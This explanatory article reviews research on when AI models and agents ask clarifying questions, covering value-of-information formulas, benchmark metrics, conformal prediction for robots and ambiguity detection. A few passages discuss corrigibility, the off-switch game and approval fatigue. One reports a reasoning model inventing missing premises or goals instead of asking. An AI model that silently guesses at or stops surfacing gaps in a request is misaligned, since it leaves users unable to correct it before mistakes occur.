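# Do more capable language models ask fewer and better-targeted clarifying questions?

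## What clarifying questions are for and how they are measured

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks its user to get information, a preference or a permission that the task needs. Most users' requests leave out details, which usually don't matter but sometimes do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a coding system that is building a daily sales report and does not know which time zone defines a business day. The system can guess, for instance by using the time zone of the server it runs on. It can also look for the answer in older reports or in code that already handles dates, or ask the person who wants the report.

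A wrong guess can put sales from around midnight on the wrong day, possibly for months. A stated guess is less dangerous than a silent one, because a reader who sees the assumption can object to it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write a long answer. It uses a classifier to sort responses to vague queries by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign that the agent noticed a gap. Because the classifier uses only the response, it cannot distinguish a model that missed the gap from one that detected it and guessed silently.

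Searching for the answer takes computing and time, and can fail. Each failed search also makes the next one less promising, because it is evidence that the records do not hold the answer. Asking avoids the search but takes the user's attention. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the work waits for a reply, and the loss of users' trust in a system that asks too much. Wang and colleagues apply separate penalties for notifying the person and for the person's answer, so a question that the system withdraws after finding the answer elsewhere still incurs the notification penalty. A question is worth asking when its value of information, the expected improvement from knowing the answer before acting, outweighs these drawbacks.

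People who want AI systems to stay correctable have a particular reason to care about that burden. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a mathematical analysis of a robot and a human who can switch it off, attributes a machine's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about its own objective. It also predicts a trade-off between the strength of that incentive and the value a system can generate. An assistant that asks about a time zone does something similar on a small scale, because it lets a person decide while changing course is still easy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this deference, and includes cases where the system believes it knows better than the human. It also warns that too much deference can be catastrophic, for example if an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid lets a single person decide to shut it down.

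Too many questions can also ruin the oversight they are supposed to provide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. A system that checks with people also has to compete with systems that do not. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), on designing goals that accept correction, criticizes earlier work for not specifying any goals that were both correctable and competitive with the alternatives. If more capable models need fewer questions to find out what people want, keeping a person involved takes less of that person's time. But if the models merely stop asking, the user saves the same time and loses the chance to correct them.

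### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings. An underspecified request lacks information that the model needs to do what the user wants. In a typical ambiguity from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November. A model can give both dates instead of asking which one the user meant, but it can rarely cover every possibility this way when information is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference within one task. The full request asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information names the file without saying what to produce.

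Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" for both kinds, while Pu and colleagues reserve it for missing information. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that then names southern ones. Contradictions make up 22% of the gaps in its test.

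Research on clarifying questions started with people and search engines. According to *ConvAI3* (2020), studies from 2017 and 2018 examined the clarifying questions that users asked each other on Stack Exchange forums. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) brought the task to conversational search and found that one good question, chosen with perfect knowledge, could improve the precision of the top result by over 150% in relative terms. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million showings of a question panel in Microsoft's Bing and found that specific questions ("Who are you shopping for?") drew far more clicks than generic ones. In the same year, Min and colleagues found that over half of the Google queries they sampled were ambiguous, though their task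 was to list every plausible answer, not to ask the user. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) used 5,653 ambiguous questions for three successive tasks: detecting the ambiguity, asking about it, and answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, returned to Min and colleagues' AmbigQA data to separate recognising an ambiguity from asking about it. By then the newest tests had moved to agents, which do long tasks where interruptions have a real downside.

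### How the tests work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A harness is the software that gives the model its context and tools and runs its steps. The harness can greatly affect how often a model asks questions. In the 20,160 runs by Huang and colleagues, ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of a single harness. We therefore learn little about two models by comparing them in different harnesses.

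Most of these tests also contain a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person. Pu and colleagues delete passages from a complete task description and give the simulated user the original. It answers only questions about the deleted passages and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. Trinh and colleagues use a more restricted simulated user, which compares each question with a list of known gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Huang and colleagues have no simulated user, so an agent that asks for clarification gets no reply. They estimate what an answer would have been worth from runs in which the same model and harness had the full description.

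Simulated users make tests cheap and repeatable, and they never get tired or annoyed. But the results can depend on how much information they volunteer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which the model reviews each question against a record of earlier answers before asking it. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, the procedure raised task results by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what they were asked for, but lowered them by 2.5 points when simulated users followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of simulated user behaves more like real users.

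### The measures

The ask rate is the share of runs in which the model asks at least one question. It doesn't measure how well the model asks, and what counts as a question varies between tests. Huang and colleagues count every explicit request for task information or permission, while Zhang and colleagues exclude exchanges that a company's rules require, such as verifying a customer's identity.

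Trinh and colleagues measure quality with two shares. Question precision, P, is the share of the questions that address a real gap. Gap recall, R, is the share of the real gaps that the questions resolve. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their own example is a task with five gaps and an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Precision is 4/50, or 8%. Recall is 4/5, or 80%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, about 14.5%, where an ordinary average would have given a respectable-looking 44%. The same formula gives these scores for other ways of handling the task:

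| Questions asked | Gaps resolved (of 5) | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The middle rows show a weakness in Ask-F1, which scores an agent that asks one good question and leaves four gaps open above an agent that asks 50 and resolves every gap. Only the lower-scoring agent could have finished the task, because in the test by Trinh and colleagues a task cannot succeed while any gap remains. When each useful question resolves one gap, Ask-F1 gives a wasted question the same weight as a missed gap, but a user whose report goes to the tax office might weigh them very differently.

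Gain per question is the improvement in task results from being able to ask, divided by the number of questions asked. On 100 tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues found that the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 32 percentage points when it could ask questions. It asked 186 questions in total, a gain of 0.17 points per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but it asked more than twice as many questions, so its gain per question was 0.07 points.

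These values depend on how many runs the total covers, so they can be compared only within one test. The measure is also biased toward models that rarely ask. On a set of office tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model (0.24), with an ask rate of 18% and a total gain of 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger total gain, 7.1 points, but gained only 0.08 per question.

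All of these measures weight every question equally. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how much of the user's attention each question takes. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. Asking a customer to confirm their only order adds nearly the full unit for avoidability, while proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve adds little. Human judgments give this approach some support. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the judgments that were not ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention score more tiring.

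The question of whether more capable models ask "fewer and better-targeted" questions has three parts: whether they ask fewer questions per task, whether a larger share of their questions is useful (precision), and whether they miss fewer gaps (recall). One measure can improve while another gets worse. Between GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.4, recall on the software tasks of Trinh and colleagues rose from 23.5% to 27.0%, while precision fell from 56.5% to 52.3%.

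Asking fewer questions can be a good or a bad sign. On telecom customer service, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But on a shopping task in the same study, users held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31.1% of them. Fewer questions on that task would mostly have meant more unmet requirements.

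### Three meanings of "more capable"

Studies that seem to answer the title question often make different comparisons. Some compare larger and smaller models from the same family, which is the best way to isolate the effect of size, provided the developer trained them alike. *CLEAT* (2026) applied one training method for clarification to three open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On one of its two test sets, final answers became more accurate with size, but coverage of the missing points was highest for the 4-billion-parameter model.

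Researchers comparing commercial models have to rely on product tiers, and which tier asks more can depend on the task. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher ask rate than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on tool use (63% against 50%) but a lower one on office work (18% against 32%).

Other studies vary the amount of reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts. Where a developer lets users set this amount, studies can change it while keeping the model the same. More reasoning can greatly improve general skill, though the gain varies by model. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which measures task success and not asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% at the low setting to 55.9% at the high one, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

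Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning leads models to ask more clarifying questions. It gives them more room to notice missing information, but also to fill it in themselves. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that reasoning-oriented models asked more clarifying questions, and that prompting other models to reason step by step could partly reproduce this effect. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) presents cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 received maths problems with a premise or the goal removed. The model tried to supply the missing premise itself, or invented a goal in its first paragraph of reasoning and solved for that.

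The most common comparison, and the hardest to interpret, is between newer and older generations. A new generation can differ from its predecessor in size, training data, how much it reasons and what its developer rewarded during training, all at once. The rewards matter because training can change how a model asks questions without improving its general skill. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, and the model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Trinh and colleagues kept the model fixed at 32 billion parameters and rewarded it for well-aimed questions, and both precision and recall rose. So when GPT-6-Astra gains far more from its questions than GPT-4.1, the comparison alone cannot show whether the cause is greater capability, training to ask well, or both.

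## When a question is worth the user's time

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how much it is worth paying for information before making a choice. Applied to clarifying questions, their calculation turns the comparison between the value of information and the drawbacks of asking into a formula:

Ask if Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)] > c

Here a is an action the model could take, and U(a) is how good the result would be for the user. The model can't be sure of U(a), because U(a) depends on what the user wants, so the model uses the expected value E[U(a)], an average over the user's possible wishes weighted by their probabilities. The term max_a E[U(a)] is the expected value of the best action available now. P(y) is the probability that the user gives answer y, and E[U(a) | y] is the expected value of an action after that answer. The first term averages the expected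 value of the best action for each possible answer, weighted by P(y). The difference between the two terms is the value of information, and c is the burden of asking, on the same scale as U.

Suppose a model has written a report meant for one of two teams. Sending it to the right team is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one is worth −10, and asking the user subtracts 2. If the model is 80% confident in one team, sending the report there without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A reliable answer would raise that to 10. The answer is therefore worth 4, which is more than the 2 subtracted for asking, so the model should ask.

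| Confidence | Value of a mistake | Acting now | Acting after the answer | Value of the answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | Ask |
| 95% | −10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | Act |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 | Ask |

In all three cases the value of the answer is (1 − p)(G + L), where p is the model's confidence, G is the gain from the right choice and L is the loss from the wrong one. The model should ask whenever its confidence is below 90% if the loss is 10, and below about 98% if the loss is 100. A fixed instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" therefore stops working when the stakes change.

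An answer has value only if it can change what the model does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model which always picks the best of a fixed set of actions can't expect to do worse after hearing an answer, but it may not do better either. Suppose a model is 95% confident about which of two teams should get a report, and the user names the right team only nine times out of ten. If the user names the other team, the model's first choice is still more likely to be right, at about 68%, so the model would send the report there whatever the user said and gains nothing by asking.

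Being able to correct a mistake afterwards also lowers the value of asking. Suppose the user sees the address before the report goes out and can fix it, which lowers the outcome's value from 10 to 7. At 80% confidence, acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, and the answer to a question is worth only 0.6. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this into REVOIR, a procedure that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. They tested it on ambiguous trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total. The other methods they tested asked more questions in that setting than when users could not correct them. Correction doesn't reduce the value of asking before actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

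### What greater capability should change

Greater capability changes several terms of the formula, and not all in the same direction. Better inference raises p. A model that can infer the intended team from the report's content might go from 80% to 95% confidence, and then it should stop asking. Better lookup also raises p, for example if the model finds last month's report and sees who received it.

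A user's answer is worth more when the model is better at completing the job. Suppose a model fails at half its jobs, and a failed job is worth 0 whichever team it was for. If the model is 80% confident about the team, acting now is worth 3 and acting after the answer is worth 5. The answer adds only 2, which isn't enough to justify the user's time. If the model improves until it completes 90% of its jobs, the same answer adds 3.6, and the model should ask. Improving a model can therefore make more questions worth asking.

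Some facts exist only in the user's head, so some questions remain useful however capable the model is. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves out the budget, the preferred departure times and how the user feels about layovers. If half of all users want one option and half want the other, and nothing in the records separates them, even the best model can only estimate a 50% chance of each. With the stakes of the first example, the answer is then worth 10. A question is useful only if the missing fact matters enough to justify c, so a model should still guess at details such as the font.

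If capable models follow the rule, they should stop asking about things they could infer or find, and keep asking about preferences and permissions that only the user can supply.

This also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time, it will skip a question whose answer is worth 4 points when asking takes away 2, and so lose 2 points on average. Confidence does not reliably become more accurate from one model generation to the next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, with reasoning switched off. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate tended to shrink in newer Claude models but showed no trend in the Llama or GPT families. These estimates are about whether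 the model can do the task, not whether it understands what the user meant. A model that overrates its understanding of the request asks too little, while one that overrates its ability to do the task asks too much, because it overestimates how much an answer would help.

### Estimating the value of a question

The formula requires numbers for the probabilities and the values. Dong and colleagues get the probabilities by prompting the language model, without extra training. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then takes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and predicts how the user would answer if they wanted each of those things. Weighting the predictions by the probabilities gives P(y).

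Next, the procedure adds an imagined question and answer to the conversation and has the model estimate the user's wishes again. This shows which action would be best after that answer, and its value. The procedure repeats this for every answer to every question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the model acts. Otherwise it asks the chosen question, reads the real answer and starts over.

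The tests of the procedure used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, worth 1 point, the model had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In the second, worth 10 points, it had to identify one of 15 illnesses, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. The third was flight booking, where the model saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was an online shop, with details removed from the shopping requests.

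The researchers compared the procedure with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best one in the comparison. The procedure did at least as well in 18 of 20 conditions.

Two games show why the procedure does better than a confidence threshold. Each question carried a 0.05-point penalty. In the animal game, the procedure stopped after eight questions with the right guess, an alpaca, though the model was only 55% confident. A 90% threshold would have continued the game until question 17. In the diagnosis game, the model reached the threshold after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The procedure continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis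 to constipation.

The procedure's largest gain over the best simple policy was 1.36 points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined guessing games at a penalty of 0.05 per question. It scored 5.01 out of a possible 20, counting ten animal games and one diagnosis, while always asking five questions scored 3.65. Dong and colleagues describe this as a gain in a high-penalty setting, but the procedure did worse than simpler policies at the higher penalties they tested. At 0.10 per question, it scored 0.90 points less than a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. This should not happen with accurate estimates, because the procedure can always choose to ask nothing, so the model must have overvalued its questions. The paper's appendix also reports a smaller lead at 0.05, where the procedure scored 4.05 and simply prompting the model to ask when unsure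 scored 3.79.

The benefit also varied by domain. In the flight domain, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions as with a fixed four. In the shop domain, with a question penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52 with the procedure and 0.54 without asking any questions.

The two models also behaved differently under the same rule. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per animal game and identified 74% of the animals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 4.2 and identified 15%. The formula predicts this difference if one model can make better use of each answer. But on flights GPT-4.1 asked slightly fewer questions than Gemini, and two models from different developers are too few to establish a pattern.

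### Why a similar rule failed in customer service

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues adapted this procedure as a gate that checks an agent's questions before the user sees them. They tested it with eight models on three kinds of customer service and a shopping task. The gate did not reduce the burden on users: the measure of user attention was 29.5 when agents could ask freely and 30.7 with the gate, while task scores fell from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100. A simple limit of one to three questions lowered the attention measure to 13.7, with a task score of 44.7.

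Some of this was due to the gate's design. A question passed if its estimated value was above 0.27, but in a sample from three GPT models the median estimate was 0.45, and 82% of the best questions passed. The gate checked only clarifications, so confirmations and suggestions went straight to the user. In customer service, if the gate rejected two revisions of a question, the agent sent the question anyway.

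Zhang and colleagues then built a stricter version of the gate for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6-Astra, which checked every optional question and blocked those it rejected. It cut questions per session from 3.40 to 1.73 or 0.44, depending on the threshold. But the agents scored 4.2 and 3.0 points lower than agents that had a plain limit and took up the same amount of the user's attention. In a further test, they put the gate inside the plain limit. The agents asked as many questions as before, but a judge model rated these questions 8.8 points lower in value, on a 100-point scale, than those the models chose without the gate. Task results at equal attention were also 4.6 points lower.

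One likely cause is that the gate measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, instead of calculating the value in the formula, which takes into account what the answer would do for the task. In the example of the two teams, suppose it is also unclear whether the user would like a blue or a green cover. Asking about the color would raise the model's confidence from 50% to 100%, while asking about the team would raise it only from 80% to 100%. A gate based on certainty would therefore select the color question, and if only one question were allowed, the report might go to the wrong team.

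Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this difference by running REVOIR in its normal form, which estimates the expected task result, and in a second form that estimates only the reduction in uncertainty. With Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia questions, the normal form reached its best accuracy score, 0.553, with 5.6 questions. The second form never exceeded 0.540, even with nine. The difference in accuracy is small, but the whole range was narrow, from 0.495 when the model asked nothing to 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on uncertainty came close to REVOIR in accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Choosing questions to reduce uncertainty mostly leads to unnecessary questions, which is a serious drawback for an agent that can ask only one to three.

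The model's estimates could also have been poor. Animals and illnesses come from a list, so the model can consider every possibility, but a customer can want almost anything and the gate considered at most five interpretations. Among the questions the gate approved, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the model's estimates and the judge model's ratings. A model that already chooses its questions well can lose more from a crude filter, and the gate's disadvantage was largest for the newest model. At equal attention, GPT-4.1 scored 2.2 points lower with the gate than with the procedure that reviews each question against a record of earlier answers. GPT-5.4 scored 3.2 points lower and GPT-6-Astra scored 6.1 points lower.

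The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both included the shopping task, where the original procedure had gained little over simpler policies. Zhang and colleagues also point out that they tested their own adaptation, not the original method in its original setting.

A simulated household test suggests that the rule can work outside closed lists when it uses the task result. An agent cooks meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR the profiles of other users as examples, and it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about six percentage points below REVOIR. Without the example profiles, REVOIR only matched that agent, but it asked one-eleventh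 as many questions. REVOIR was scored on the same quantity it tried to maximize, the share of satisfied preferences, and few real tasks make that possible.

More reasoning did not lead models to make this calculation unprompted. On the trivia task, GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

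### Asking under a guarantee

The value-of-information rule requires setting a penalty for mistakes and another for questions. In a different approach, the user chooses a success rate and the model asks as often as needed to reach it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind for robots that plan with a language model. The language models it used are long out of date, but later work still builds on the method.

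In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities may be badly off, so before using them, the method runs the model on a few hundred practice situations in which people have marked the correct option, and records the probability the model gave to that option.

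Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.3 in 85% of the practice situations. To succeed 85% of the time, the robot then keeps every option with a probability of 0.3 or more. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal bowl gets 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.80, no other option can reach 0.3, so the robot picks the plastic bowl without asking. The real method sets the cutoff slightly lower, in case the practice situations happened to be unrepresentative.

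Statisticians call this conformal prediction. If new situations are drawn from the same distribution as the practice ones, the set contains the correct option at least 85% of the time. If the person picks the correct option whenever the set has several, the robot chooses the right step at least that often. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot has to be able to carry out the step, and the model has to receive an accurate description of the scene.

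Because the success rate is fixed, the method offers an unusually clean way to compare language models. A worse model doesn't fail more often. It asks for more help. Ren and colleagues compared three models on kitchen tasks with a target of 85%:

| Language model | Correct plans | Average number of options in the set | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
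| PaLM 2-L with instruction tuning | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

GPT-3.5 needed help more often because it favored options D and E over A and B regardless of what they contained. This bias is a flaw in how it answered multiple-choice questions and needn't reflect weaker planning. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, did not change how often the robot asked, but it shortened the list that the person had to choose from. The comparison therefore shows that better probabilities save human effort at a given success rate, but not that larger or generally more capable models have better probabilities.

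A robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, a task with several steps, often needed help. To reach a target success rate of 75%, it needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed 38% of the tasks.

The guarantee also makes no distinction between minor and dangerous mistakes. Putting a banana in the wrong bin and putting a metal bowl in the microwave each count as one failure. Because the guarantee holds on average over all situations, a robot can meet its target and still make most of its mistakes where they do the most damage. A user could set a higher target for dangerous tasks, but deciding how much higher means weighing the harm of mistakes against the burden of extra questions, which the method was supposed to avoid.

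Several later methods try to get the same guarantee with less human help. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions for robots into logical formulas, one piece at a time. When the first model's set contains more than one option, a second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the options in both. It asks a person only if more than one is left. *Conf-Gen* (2026) similarly guarantees, with a chosen probability, that a chatbot has asked enough questions before it answers. A higher probability requires more questions.

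*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out every step. The robot simulates several movements in advance, and a vision-language model describes each outcome and compares it with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot acts, and if several fit, it asks a clarifying question. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to guide its arm. This separates unclear requests from tasks the robot can't do, for which a clarifying question would waste the person's time.

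They also found that how often the robot asks depends heavily on how the model arrives at its probabilities. In one task, the robot is told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. When all the simulated movements ended at the right-hand hole, the model tended to choose that hole with great confidence and overlook that the user might be left-handed. If the calibration uses probabilities like these, the cutoff has to be very generous to reach the target, so the robot asks about nearly everything. Having the model reason step by step first did not fix this, and in some versions the robot asked almost every time.

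The model did better when it listed the user's possible intentions, estimated how likely each one was, and only then judged the movements under each intention. Yuan and colleagues set a target of 85% and reached it this way in simulation and on two real tasks, with fewer clarifications than the other ways of getting probabilities needed for similar reliability. Each evaluation used only 40 situations, but the improvement did not require a more capable model, since the same model asked fewer unnecessary questions once it had considered what the user might want.

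## Noticing that a request is ambiguous or incomplete

A value-of-information calculation starts from a list of things the user might want. If the list has only one item, every question has a value of zero, because no answer could change what the model does. A model must therefore notice a gap in the request before it can judge whether a question is worth the user's time.

### Ways to detect a gap

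The simplest method is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous, but in 2024 this barely worked. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on queries such as "Tell me how to reach New York", which leaves out the starting point. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 54% of the queries correctly on average, not much better than guessing. Llama 2 scored 51% with both 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tended to call most queries ambiguous, including the clear ones.

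Another method looks for inconsistency. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. If ten answers to "When did the team win the championship?" name five different years, the question may be ambiguous. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. But a model that correctly identifies the team the user means also gives inconsistent answers if it can't retrieve the year.

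Some methods reword the question before each answer to test whether the wording changes the result. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model has to interpret a question before rewording it, and may write its interpretation into the new version. A rewording such as "When did the Lakers last win the championship?" has only one answer, so the ambiguity disappears before the method can measure it. Chen and colleagues instead change the wording with fixed rules that involve no interpretation. The rules swap in a synonym, replace "when" with "at what time", or put "Hey so" in front of the question. The model answers the original five times and each variant once, and the detector measures how much all the answers disagree.

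They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on 200 questions from conversations about a text, half of them ambiguous:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.493 | 0.560 | 0.506 |
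| Small rule-based changes | 0.615 | 0.634 | 0.650 |

Even a score of 0.65 means that the detector misranks about one pair in three, which makes it a poor basis for interrupting someone. On questions from AmbigQA, the rule-based method scored 0.630 with Qwen but only 0.501 and 0.516 with the other two models. Direct judgment did not improve with model size on either set of text questions. On one set of questions about images, its score rose from 0.359 with a 3-billion-parameter model to 0.594 with 8 billion parameters and 0.719 with 27 billion. But these models come from three different families, so something other than size may explain the difference.

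A more informative method separates doubt about the meaning from doubt about the facts. In input clarification ensembling, one of the methods compared by Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, the model writes several clarified versions of a question and answers each version several times. The total spread of the answers then splits into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

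Y is the answer and C is the clarified version of the request. I(Y; C) is the spread in the answers that comes from differences between versions, and E[H(Y | C)] is the average spread that remains within a version.

For example, the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is ambiguous because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has the right actor for each film and treats the films as equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about which film the user means, and a clarifying question would remove it. A model that considers only the 2016 film and gives two actresses equal probability also has one bit of uncertainty, but about the facts. It should look up the cast, since the user presumably doesn't know it either. A weakness of this method is that the model has to generate the readings itself, and any reading it misses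 adds nothing to I(Y; C).

### An incomplete shopping request

Repeated sampling uses a lot of compute when an agent takes many steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the agent write down two numbers at each step, its uncertainty about the request and its confidence in the next action.

Matsnev tests an agent in a simulated online shop, deleting details such as color and material from half of the requests. A request for a black leather wallet under $40, for example, would become a request for a wallet under $40. Before acting, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request. A rating of 0 means the request is complete, 0.5 means it leaves open a choice the user probably cares about, and 1 means critical details are missing. Matsnev instructs the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. If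 the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification, and the shop then reveals the full request. Otherwise, the agent searches or clicks, and rates its confidence that this step will help.

In the two baselines, the agent rates only its confidence in the action, though it is also told to seek clarification when the goal is ambiguous. One baseline keeps earlier ratings in the agent's memory and the other doesn't. With only this rating, low confidence could mean that the shop sells forty similar wallets or that the agent doesn't know the color. High confidence could mean that the agent has settled on a brown wallet and sees no problem.

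Matsnev ran each method on about 100 tasks per model. The scores below combine precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, but they count tasks instead of questions. Precision is the share of the agent's clarification requests that came in incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked for clarification.

| Model | F1, confidence only | F1, confidence kept in memory | F1, two numbers | Tasks judged correctly, two numbers |
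|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 | 56% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 21% |

The two-number method had the highest F1 for every model, but only GLM-4.7 beat the 0.667 that an agent would get by requesting clarification in every task (50% precision, 100% recall). Some of the improvement therefore comes from asking more often rather than from telling incomplete requests apart from complete ones. GPT-OSS-120B did far worse than random guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been reasonable questions about choices that even the full requests left open.

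GPT-5.1 completed 24.5% of the shopping tasks with the simplest baseline, more than twice as many as any other model, but it was among the worst at noticing incomplete requests. With the two-number method, it noticed only 11% of them, while GLM-4.7 noticed 83%. GPT-5.1's task success also fell to 13.6%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 11.2% to 19.0%. Across all models and all five of Matsnev's test sets, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest baseline to 27.0% with the two-number method. Matsnev attributes this to agents focusing their reasoning on whether the request was complete and thinking too little about the action.

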